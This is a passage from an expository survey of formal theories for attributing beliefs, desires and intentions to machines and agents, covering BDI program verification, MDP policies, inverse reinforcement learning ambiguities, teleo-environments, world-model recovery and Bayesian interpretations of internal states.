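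They tested a prototype on two robots that clean a grid of nine squares. One robot searches for dirt and calls the other to help clean it. The searcher initially believes that three squares are dirty, but the third is actually clean. The prototype confirmed that whenever the searcher believes a certain corner square is dirty, both robots eventually go there and clean it. It rejected the claim that the searcher eventually cleans the third square after intending to go there, because the robot finds nothing to clean. Each property took about a second or less to check.

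Every statement about these robots' attitudes now has a definite truth value, and the belief about the third square can be false. But the designer writes the internal programs, and the set K, which describes everything the robots can do, doesn't determine B, D or I. In the test, the modules for beliefs, desires and intentions also contained rules that triggered actions, so the labels belonged to working parts of the model, but the definition doesn't require this. Another designer could keep the same K and give a robot a different D, which would change what it desires without changing anything it does.

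### Attitudes as stored formulas

In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, a summary of their 2009 course, Alechina and Logan argue that even interpreted systems are not properly grounded. Engineers decide what an agent knows by looking at its variables, so they shouldn't have to examine every other global state in which those variables have the same values. Examining those states also credits the agent with knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose an agent's local state occurs in only one global state, which always leads to one in which a valve bursts. The agent then "knows" that the valve will burst at the next step, even if its memory contains nothing about valves.

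They propose a fixed translation instead. An agent has a finite number of memory locations, each holding one of finitely many values. A map A takes the agent's state s to a finite set of basic propositions and negations of basic propositions, and

the agent believes p in state s if p belongs to A(s).

If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, A might translate this into the belief that it is 20 degrees outside. A might instead translate every value above 20 into the single belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and the location has no value, the agent has no belief about the temperature. An agent with two sensors can believe both p and not p.

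The translation stays the same whether or not the beliefs are true. The broken door sensor of the previous section therefore now gives a false belief when its latch reads "open" at a closed door. The machine that stored the product of two primes believes only what A assigns to its memory, so it need not believe anything about the factors.

Fagin and colleagues considered defining belief by a list of formulas but objected that belief would then have no interesting logical properties. Alechina and Logan reply that the properties of belief should come from the agent's program. If a program applies rules to its stored facts until it can derive nothing more, we can ascribe all its conclusions to it as beliefs, provided that it finishes quickly enough for our purposes. If its rules could keep producing new facts forever and we look at its state every ten minutes, we should ascribe only what it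 can derive in ten minutes. It is safest to treat each inference as a separate change of state.

Some programming languages for BDI agents have explicit stores of beliefs and goals, which makes the translation simple. In SimpleAPL, for example, a program believes p if p is in its belief store. Alechina and Logan's example is a program that controls a vacuum cleaner with two rooms to clean. Cleaning a room uses up the battery, and the program goes to room 2 to recharge it. It starts in room 1 with a charged battery and applies one rule in each round.

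| Round | Rule that applies | Actions | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal of a clean room 1, battery charged | clean | in room 1, room 1 clean, battery flat |
| 2 | battery flat | move right, charge | in room 2, room 1 clean, battery charged |
| 3 | goal of a clean room 2, battery charged | clean | in room 2, both rooms clean, battery flat |

The program could also clean room 2 first. The researchers used an automated theorem prover to show that three rounds are enough whichever order it chooses.

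Strictly, they proved that the program will *believe* that both rooms are clean. In SimpleAPL, the programmer specifies which beliefs to add and remove after each action, so the program adds "room 1 is clean" to its store after running the motor, even if the nozzle is blocked. The same proof would work if we replaced "clean" with "painted" throughout the program. The method guarantees that the formulas in the store change as the proof describes, but the connection between a formula and a room depends on the designer's choice of words and on the equipment.

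Rafael Bordini and colleagues had checked programs in a similar language, AgentSpeak(F), in 2003. They counted a program as intending φ if achieving φ was a goal in a plan that it was executing or had suspended. By this definition, a program's intentions depend only on its present state, not on what happens to it later, such as having its memory wiped. Their official logic used accessibility relations, but Alechina and Logan argue that anyone who verifies a real program will end up using its stores instead.

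A store of a program's current intentions doesn't determine which one the program should drop when two conflict. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, grounds this choice in the program's plans. It defines intention revision by constraints and preferences on the ways those plans could run in future, so revision can depend on how good the remaining intentions are as well as whether they are consistent. Two programs with the same plans and the same conflict could therefore drop different intentions if their preferences differed.

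### Intentions and policies

An agent can also choose its actions without storing any intentions. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking each action in each state. A policy gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy yields the greatest expected reward. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) describes how to translate between policies and intentions.

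They take an intention to be a state that an agent has committed to bringing about, and call a sequence of actions for reaching it an i-plan. An i-plan obeys a policy if it contains the action that the policy gives for every state the agent expects to pass through. They proved that if a BDI agent always chooses the intention and the i-plan with the greatest expected utility, and breaks ties as the optimal policy does, its i-plans obey that policy. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the agent's choices and the optimal policy maximise the same quantity. The result explains why most BDI agents fall short of the optimum. They usually commit to an intention before planning how to achieve it, so they don't yet know what achieving it will take.

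To find an intention in a policy, one follows the policy from the current state, assuming each action has its most likely result, until the value of the states stops rising. The state where this happens is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the i-plan. For example, if the policy gives action a₃ in state 18, which leads to state 23, and action a₂ in state 23, which leads to the intended state 28, the i-plan is a₃ followed by a₂.

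In the other direction, Simari and Parsons give the first action of an i-plan a value equal to the plan's utility, the second twice that value, the third three times, and so on. All other actions get the value 0. An agent that always prefers higher values will then carry out the plan. Value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes each state's value from the values of the states it leads to, can fill in the remaining values so that an agent that strays from the plan can return to it. The resulting policy is valid only while the agent keeps the same intention. Allowing for changes of intention requires working out what the BDI agent would do in every state, which takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. Simari and Parsons accept that their translation is mainly of theoretical interest.

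*Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* also compares MDP and BDI agents on Tileworld, a simulated grid in which agents fill holes. It reports that the MDP agents consistently did better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly.

The translation lets us find intentions in a machine that has only a table of states and actions. But the intentions we find depend on the values as well as the table, and different values can produce the same policy. Suppose a robot drives to an office, leaves a parcel and drives on to a charger. If the values peak at the office, the robot intends to reach the office. If they rise all the way to the charger, the office is only a stop on the way, even though the robot makes the same movements.

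A policy, which is a table giving the best action for each state, also leaves out Bratman's idea of commitment. If someone pushes the robot off course, it takes the best action for its new state, which may lead it to a different goal. The table contains no intention that the robot could be said to have abandoned. Researchers have since looked for plans inside trained networks, where there might be evidence of commitment that a table of actions doesn't show.

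### Patterns of input and action

Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, ground attitudes without looking inside the agent at all. They assume that an agent's internal state depends only on the inputs it has received, so two copies with the same history are in the same state. An observer can then describe the state by describing the history. Their simplest definition of belief is that

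an agent believes p if it has received the input that p and has not since received the input that not p.

They define an intention by what the agent does later. A statement about the agent's history counts as an intention to perform an action, given some opportunity, if two conditions hold:

- Whenever the statement is true and the agent believes that it has the opportunity, the agent performs the action then or later.
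- Whenever the agent performs the action, the statement was true at some point before then, or is true now, together with the belief in the opportunity.

A desire relates to an intention as an intention relates to an action. The agent forms the intention when, and only when, it has the desire and believes that there is a suitable further reason. Dropping the "only when" condition allows for unintended actions or for intentions without a desire behind them.

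In their example, an observer watches an animal whose view of food is sometimes blocked by a screen. The observer records four sequences, each with time steps numbered 0 to 5.

| Sequence | Food visible | Screen in the way | Animal eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | never |
| 4 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 5 |

The animal has the opportunity to eat when the screen is absent. Jonker and colleagues found that the statement "the animal sees food now and has previously seen food disappear" meets the conditions for an intention to eat. In the third sequence food never disappears, and the animal never eats. The corresponding desire arises when the animal sees that there is no food but has seen some before.

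Four short sequences allow more than one answer. The statement "the animal sees food now and saw some at step 0 or 1" also meets both conditions in all four. If an animal has had food in view from the start, it intends to eat under this statement but not under the earlier one. An observer would need to see such a case to choose between them.

Jonker and colleagues wanted to use these definitions to predict and influence behaviour. In one of their examples, an employee tends to refuse urgent tasks that arrive without warning. His manager has noticed that his desire to avoid a task leads to an intention only if he believes capable colleagues are free. The intention leads to a refusal only if he also believes his own diary is full. The manager can therefore warn him in advance, tell him nobody else has the expertise, or take something out of his diary.

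If someone calls an agent's internal states beliefs or intentions, we can use the definitions to test those labels. A memory location represents the belief that p only if it is on exactly when the agent's history fits the definition of believing p. The vacuum cleaner's "room 1 is clean" fails this test because the program stores it after running the motor, not after receiving a report about the floor. It passes if we treat the end of the cleaning action as a report that the room is clean. The observer has to know already what counts as an input and what the input is about. Jonker and colleagues call this a severe assumption, because it can be hard to tell whether a movement is an action by the agent.

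They also decline to claim that a belief or an intention causes what follows it. Their conditions concern only which patterns come before which others, so an internal state could meet them without affecting anything. For example, a light on a robot's back that comes on whenever the robot is about to open a door would represent an intention to open it, even if cutting the wire to the light would not change what the robot does.

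### The bacterium

In 2001 Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur, working with biochemists, applied this approach to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose internal workings were already well known. They described it as having beliefs, desires and intentions about its food, and matched these to biochemical states inside the cell.

The way *E. coli* handles lactose shows why such a match is possible. The cell uses glucose before lactose, and makes large amounts of the proteins that import and digest lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. It converts some of the lactose into a related sugar, which pulls a repressor protein off the DNA. When glucose is scarce, the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, rises. If both happen, the cell makes many copies of the messenger RNA from which it builds the import protein. We could match the released repressor to the belief that lactose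 is present, high cyclic AMP to the belief that glucose is scarce, and the messenger RNA to the intention to import lactose.

These states affect what the cell does, unlike the light on the robot's back. Biologists often add IPTG, a chemical that releases the repressor but that the cell can't digest. If glucose is scarce, the cell then builds proteins for importing lactose even when there is no lactose, as one would expect of an agent with a false belief. The released repressor also resembles a belief more than a command, because the cell makes these proteins only in small amounts while it has plenty of glucose.

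Desires are harder to match to internal states. Suppose we ascribe to the bacterium a constant desire to feed, which leads to the intention to import lactose whenever the cell believes that lactose is present and glucose is scarce. A state represents this desire if the intention arises whenever the state and these beliefs occur together, and only then. Any state that is always present meets these conditions, so the cell's DNA would qualify, but so would the water in the cell.

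## 2018 to 2025: Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

Too many things inside the bacterium could count as its desire to feed. An observer could instead try to infer what an agent wants and believes from what it does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from a person's actions, so that another machine can act on that person's behalf. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Most theorems of this period assume that the observer has a complete account of what the agent would do in every situation, which no real program has.

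### Planners and rewards

Programs of this kind usually assume that people act optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so an observer has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a pair (p, R) compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. If a man always chooses tea over coffee, at least three pairs are compatible with that policy.

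| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | tea |
| picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | tea |
| picks tea whatever the rewards | any | any | tea |

The construction in the second row applies to every agent. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a rational planner with reward R and an anti-rational planner with reward −R behave identically in every situation. The third row shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the rewards.

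More observation wouldn't help, since the observer already knows the man's whole policy. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change the man's preferences, and if he might simply be taking the nearest cup, we can move the cups. The ambiguity here could do real harm to someone who relies on a machine to serve his preferences. A policy's regret is the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits everything the man does.

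Preferring simpler pairs does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Given a program that outputs the simplest pair compatible with a policy, a few extra lines of code can apply the pair's planner to its reward function to produce the policy. A few more can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always follows this policy and a reward of 0 for everything. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

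These results assume a reasonable programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The sensible pair has to include the size of each of a person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what he would pay for chocolate or for wine, and the policy alone doesn't determine which choices are biased.

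McCarthy had conjectured that a machine would rarely have two good but very different ascriptions of beliefs and goals. One of his criteria for a good ascription, that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, excludes the anti-rational planner. It doesn't exclude a perfectly rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, which would imply that a chess player who blunders wanted to blunder. This combination of planner and reward is also among the simplest.

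Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people already share such assumptions, which would explain why we tend to agree about one another's preferences. McCarthy had taken that agreement as evidence that rival ascriptions are rare.

### Agents and devices

An observer also has to decide whether to explain a system's behaviour by goals at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. If the system is a device, a rule connects its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 1/2, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well they predict what the system does.

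They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer compared two hypotheses: that the triangle was a device reacting only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, or that it was an agent whose goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the observer favoured the agent hypothesis by almost a thousand to one. It also favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It favoured the device hypothesis when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall.

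These results depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device hypothesis was much more probable than an agent that keeps a single goal, but much less probable than an agent that can switch goals. The triangle that turned at walls could also be described as wanting to avoid them, but the test did not include this possibility because its list of goals contained only balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

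### Transducers and teleo-environments

Orseau and colleagues fixed the environment and a short list of goals in advance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) leave both open and ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would make a system's behaviour ideal. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025).

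They represent the system's behaviour by a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output. After each output and input it becomes a new transducer, which describes the behaviour from then on. A transducer contains no information about internal state, so the two coin-counting machines have the same transducer if they always bet the same way, even though one stores both counts and the other only the difference.

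A teleo-environment is a transducer that faces the other way. It takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor values. At each step it also returns either "success" or "nothing", but the system never receives this signal. If S(π, ε) is the probability that a system with the policy π achieves success at least once in the teleo-environment ε, then π is optimal for ε if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

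An observer may then attribute ε to the system as its beliefs and goal together, which McGregor and colleagues call a permissible attribution. The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it describes the world the system would have to believe in, and the goal it would have to have, for its behaviour to be ideal.

At least one attribution of beliefs and goals is permissible for every system. In an environment where success never occurs, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom", every policy has the same success probability, 0, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore interpret a stone, a thermostat or a chess program as an ideally rational agent that believes it cannot succeed.

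### Which behaviour a description can specify

We can't predict anything about what a system will do from the doom environment. A teleo-environment with only one optimal policy is more informative, because it specifies that policy. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy can be specified by a teleo-environment if and only if the policy is deterministic.

Suppose a robot tosses a coin at a fork to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities it would have if it always went left there and if it always went right. One of these two policies must do at least as well as tossing the coin, so the random policy is never the only optimal one.

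For a deterministic policy π, McGregor and colleagues construct a testing environment that sends random sensor values, so that any situation can arise. At each step, it gives success with probability 3/4. Once the system deviates from π, it can no longer succeed. A system that follows π is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, so its success probability is below 1.

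The attributed belief is, in effect, "I must do exactly what I do, or lose all hope". It resembles the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that attributing it would rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent, but they see it as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. Being optimal for some task doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, so such a test has to restrict which tasks count, as the list of balloons did.

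The theorem guarantees that a description can pick out a single behaviour, but several descriptions may pick out the same one. Changing the probability from 3/4 to 1/2 gives a different teleo-environment that specifies the same policy. Other alternatives differ more. Dennett's thermostat, for example, could control the water in a tank instead of the heat in a room.

### Updating on not having succeeded

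As a system acts, Bayesian filtering would update the beliefs attributed to it by conditioning on each new input. McGregor and colleagues found that the update rule for teleo-environments also conditions on the signal "nothing", even though the system doesn't receive that signal and may have succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering.

Suppose an agent's first step leads to one of two environments, X and Y, which its sensors can't tell apart.

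| Environment | Probability | Success on the first step? | Action that now brings success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | yes | A |
| Y | 0.1 | no | B |

Ordinary filtering gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in X, where A works. But an agent in X has already succeeded, and further successes don't count. If the agent chooses A, its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.9. If it chooses B, and B always works in Y, the chance is 1. An optimal agent therefore chooses B, as if it were certain it was in Y.

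In general, if π is optimal for ε, then after an action and an input, the rest of π is optimal for ε updated on that action, that input and "nothing". To prove this, suppose some other continuation did better in the updated environment. Then a policy that follows π until this point and switches to the better continuation would do better than π in ε, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

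An observer who prefers ordinary filtering can get it by changing the attribution. Any ε has a version that never gives success more than once, and each policy has the same success probability in both. In the example, the agent under this new attribution believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, where its actions no longer matter. Under the first attribution, it is certain that it isn't in X. The agent's beliefs update consistently under both attributions, and both explain the same action.

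The proof assumed that the combined policy is available, but it may not be if the agent has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed any, so he can only leave with the same probability q at each one. His chance of passing the first exit and taking the second is (1 − q)q, which is highest when q is 1/2, where he succeeds a quarter of the time. If he always leaves or never leaves, he is sure to fail.

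Once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering gives an environment in which he should take the next one. A memoryless driver who exits 99 per cent of the time would do better from here, but this driver still exits only half the time. His policy was optimal, among those available to him, for the original teleo-environment but not for the updated one. He is also an exception to the theorem about deterministic policies, because his random policy is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

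McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that teleo-environments, like sets of possible worlds, can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. They also don't yet have a way to rank permissible attributions, but they think a better account of limited agents may provide one.

### Recovering a world model

Observers can learn much more if they set the goals themselves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the policy of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They assume that:

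- the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and it can get from any state to any other
- the agent has at least two actions, and their probabilities of leading to each state don't change over time
- the agent accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its policy is deterministic
- for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

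The observer recovers each probability by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with an unknown probability p at each push. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals with its first move. If it moves left, the door must then open at most k times in ten pushes, and if it moves right, more than k times. An ideal robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first move shows which outcome is more likely.

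If p is 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. The robot therefore moves right when k is 2 and left when k is 3, and this change of direction shows that p is near 0.3. More pushes give a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues show that for any transition with probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

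For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an ideal agent and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds only half as often. If an agent is ideal only for immediate outcomes, its policy may give no useful bound on any transition probability.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents that don't meet the last assumption. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

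The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan, or establish what the agent knows. Suppose an engineer works out the best first move for every bet about the door and stores the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its moves in the table meets the theorem's conditions for these bets, and we can recover p from its choices. But no entry in the table represents p, and changing an entry changes only the response to that bet. Suppose a second robot stores p and uses it to calculate the same moves. Changing the stored number can change its responses to many bets at once. Both robots have the same policy, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

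The theorem also assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the recovered model must be roughly true. To allow for false beliefs, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The same method then recovers that model, but we have to assume that the agent has one and acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour can't justify this kind of assumption about an agent's planner.

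*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses its side of each bet by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as an ideal agent, even though nothing can be inferred from its choices.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe the environment, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has tried the relevant action often enough. The first move alone shows which side of the bet the agent thinks is more likely. The goals refer to states that the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the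 goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

### Adding the causal structure

In *MetaEthical.AI* (2019), the philosopher June Ku proposed inferring an agent's beliefs and preferences from its mechanism as well as its behaviour. The proposal assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the human brains in it. The procedure searches for decision algorithms that have the same causal structure as the brain's processes. Each algorithm has states for beliefs and preferences and a rule for choosing actions. Among these, the procedure selects the one that best compresses the brain's behaviour while interpreting it as being as rational as possible. It then assigns content to the algorithm's states, starting from sense data and building up logical and causal combinations of them.

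Matching the causal structure would distinguish the two robots at the door, because only one has a state that affects its moves in all the bets. It would also show whether the man who drinks tea compares his options at all. But it can't distinguish a planner that picks the highest reward from one that picks the lowest. Suppose his brain gives each drink a number and a mechanism selects the drink with the larger one. We can call the number a reward and say that he picks the best drink, or call its negative the reward and say that he picks the worst. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism and compress his behaviour about equally well. The only reason to prefer the first is charity, which is a normative assumption.

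Nobody could carry out Ku's procedure, because it requires a complete model of a brain and the best possible compression, and no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data in every case. The proposal could still work as a definition. A brain's beliefs could be those of the best algorithm even if nobody can identify that algorithm, just as Dennett's patterns are real even if nobody recognises them.

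### Relative to a frame

Ku's procedure needs someone to specify which part of the world is the brain. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on choices like this. They take agency to require four properties, and argue that to assess any of them, an observer must first make a choice that the system doesn't determine.

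| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a boundary | where the system ends | a person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| being the source of its actions | the variables of a causal model | one set of variables may reveal an agent where another doesn't |
| a goal | which goals are meaningful | a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees |
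| adapting to its inputs | which changes in output count | a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs |

Together these choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and do not define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof.

This conclusion is arguably stronger than the support for it. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible frames give different results about the source of action in some cases, and about adaptivity for many systems. A brick might not be an agent in any plausible frame, and a person might be one in all of them. The choice of frame would then matter only for systems in between, such as thermostats.

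Something can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking along a train has different speeds relative to the train and to the track, but both speeds are objective, and physicists can calculate one from the other. Abel and colleagues haven't yet given rules for translating between their frames. Even so, once Orseau and colleagues had fixed their hypotheses, the triangle's movements determined whether it counted as an agent.

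Abel and colleagues also suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. This could exclude the frame in which a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. But predictive power can't distinguish between frames that make the same predictions, such as the two accounts of the man who drinks tea, which both predict every choice he makes.

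## 2021 to 2025: When internal states can be read as Bayesian beliefs

When two accounts of an agent predict the same behaviour, an observer can still examine the agent's internal states. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues worked out when an observer can treat a machine's internal states as probability distributions over the outside world. The observer proposes a belief for every state, and the machine's update function determines whether those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires.

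### The consistency equation

The machine has states x, inputs s and an update function u(x, s). To interpret it, the observer has to add two things:

- an interpretation map ψ, where ψ(h | x) is the probability that the machine in state x gives to the hidden state h of the world
- a model κ, where κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that a world in state h moves to state h′ and produces the input s.

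Together these determine what the machine expects at the next step. In state x, it gives the combination of input s and new hidden state h′ the probability

J(h′, s | x) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | x).

Summing over h′ gives J(s | x), the probability of the input alone. For a finite machine without randomness, the consistency equation is

J(h′, s | x) = J(s | x) ψ(h′ | u(x, s)) for every x, s and h′.

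If we divide both sides by J(s | x), the left side becomes the belief that Bayesian filtering prescribes after input s. The right side becomes the belief that the observer has assigned to the state the machine moves to. If the machine changes state at random, the equation must hold for every next state with non-zero probability.

The machine can store a summary of a probability distribution instead of the whole distribution. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking objects, stores only the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose it is tracking a parked car and stores a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 4. A sensor whose errors also have a variance of 4 then reads 12 metres. The filter updates the mean to 11 and the variance to 2, which match the correct Bayesian posterior. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, describes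 such cases as maps from a machine into an ideal filter, whose states are the probability distributions themselves. The map is correct if it passes the translate-and-update test.

### Two interpretations of the counting machine

The counting machine from the first section stores d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose an observer takes it to believe that the coin lands heads with a chance of either 2/3 or 1/3, and to have started by thinking these equally likely. A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads, so each head doubles the odds on that hypothesis and each tail halves them. The machine's belief in state d is then

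ψ(favours heads | d) = 2ᵈ / (1 + 2ᵈ).

When d is 1, the formula gives a belief of 2/3 that the coin favours heads. To check the equation for one more head, we multiply 2/3 by 2/3 to get 4/9, the probability that the coin favours heads and lands heads. The machine's total probability of heads, including the case where the coin favours tails, is 4/9 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Dividing 4/9 by 5/9 gives 4/5, which is the belief the formula assigns to d = 2. Adding 1 to the register therefore changes the machine's belief from 2/3 to 4/5, as Bayes' rule requires.

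In Virgo and colleagues' example, the chances are 3/4 and 1/4. Each head then triples the odds, and the belief 3ᵈ / (1 + 3ᵈ) also satisfies the equation.

| d | Belief that the coin favours heads, if the chances are 2/3 and 1/3 | The same belief, if they are 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

So the state d = 2 can mean a belief of 0.8 or of 0.9, and the update function is consistent with both. By choosing other coins, an observer can interpret the state as any probability between 1/2 and 1. If the observer also changes the starting odds, it can be any probability between 0 and 1.

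All these interpretations also apply to a machine that stores separate counts of heads and tails, because an observer can subtract one count from the other and then apply ψ. A new interpretation is also possible, in which the coin's chance of heads, h, could be anything from 0 to 1. If both counts start at 1, the belief in state (i, j) is a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹, and the machine expects heads next with probability i / (i + j). In state (12, 10) this is about 0.55. On the earlier interpretation with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, the probability is 0.6. The two interpretations therefore differ in what the machine expects from the next toss, as well as in which hypotheses it is considering.

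### Which machines have an interpretation

Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation. If the model has only one possible world state, the machine always assigns that state a probability of 1, and no input can conflict with this belief.

A machine without randomness can also be interpreted so that different states have different beliefs. The hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, and in the model this copy changes by the machine's own update function. The observer can choose any probabilities for the inputs. A machine in state x is then certain that the hidden state is x, and after each input it is certain of the new value. Under this interpretation, a stone that warms in the sun would be certain of a hidden quantity that always equals its own temperature. The consistency equation therefore doesn't distinguish systems with beliefs from objects like stones. Doing so requires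 a further criterion, such as McCarthy's economy.

If a finite machine has some chance of moving from any state to any other, whatever the input, it can have only trivial beliefs, which are the same in every state. This is because the equation must hold for each possible next state, but Bayes' rule allows only one posterior for a given belief and input. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a finite machine's beliefs can differ between states only if some of its transitions are impossible. The exact probabilities of the possible transitions don't matter.

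This makes the equation very hard for real hardware to satisfy. If electrical noise gives a register even a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping to any value at each step, its states can't correspond to different beliefs. A register also has a largest value, and once d reaches it, another head can't raise the machine's belief as Bayes' rule requires. It would be odd to conclude that such a machine has no beliefs about the coin when an ideal one does. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference, and these would avoid that conclusion, but their definition covers only exact updating.

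The equation also doesn't constrain how the machine responds to inputs it considers impossible. In one example, a machine has an undecided state and two states in which it is certain of one hypothesis or the other. Each input reveals the true hypothesis, so once the machine is certain, it gives the opposite input a probability of 0. If that input arrives anyway, the machine may move to any state, even at random, and the interpretation remains consistent.

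### Consistent but false

An interpretation depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, so the beliefs can be false. If we feed the counting machine tosses of a fair coin, we can still interpret it as deciding whether the chance of heads is 2/3 or 1/3. After 100 tosses, d is on average about 8 away from 0. At that distance, the machine is more than 99 per cent certain of one of the two hypotheses, although both are wrong and it has followed Bayes' rule at every step. If the coin instead alternated between heads and tails, d would alternate between 1 and 0, and the machine would never detect the pattern because its model treats the tosses as independent.

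In situated-automata theory, changing the possible histories changed what a latch knew, and nothing it knew could be false. But an observer can move a machine to a new environment and keep the same Bayesian interpretation of it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) draws a similar contrast with the free energy principle, a theory of brains and other self-maintaining systems that also assigns beliefs to internal states. The original versions of that theory derive the model from the actual environment, so the model can't differ from the environment.

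### Adding actions and goals

Biehl and Virgo extended interpretations to agents that act. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process whose state the agent can't see directly, although its inputs depend on that state. The best action depends only on the agent's current belief b, whose value is

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) reward(h, a) + γ Σₛ P(s | b, a) V(b′) ].

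Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and input s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The optimal policy π* chooses the action that gives the maximum.

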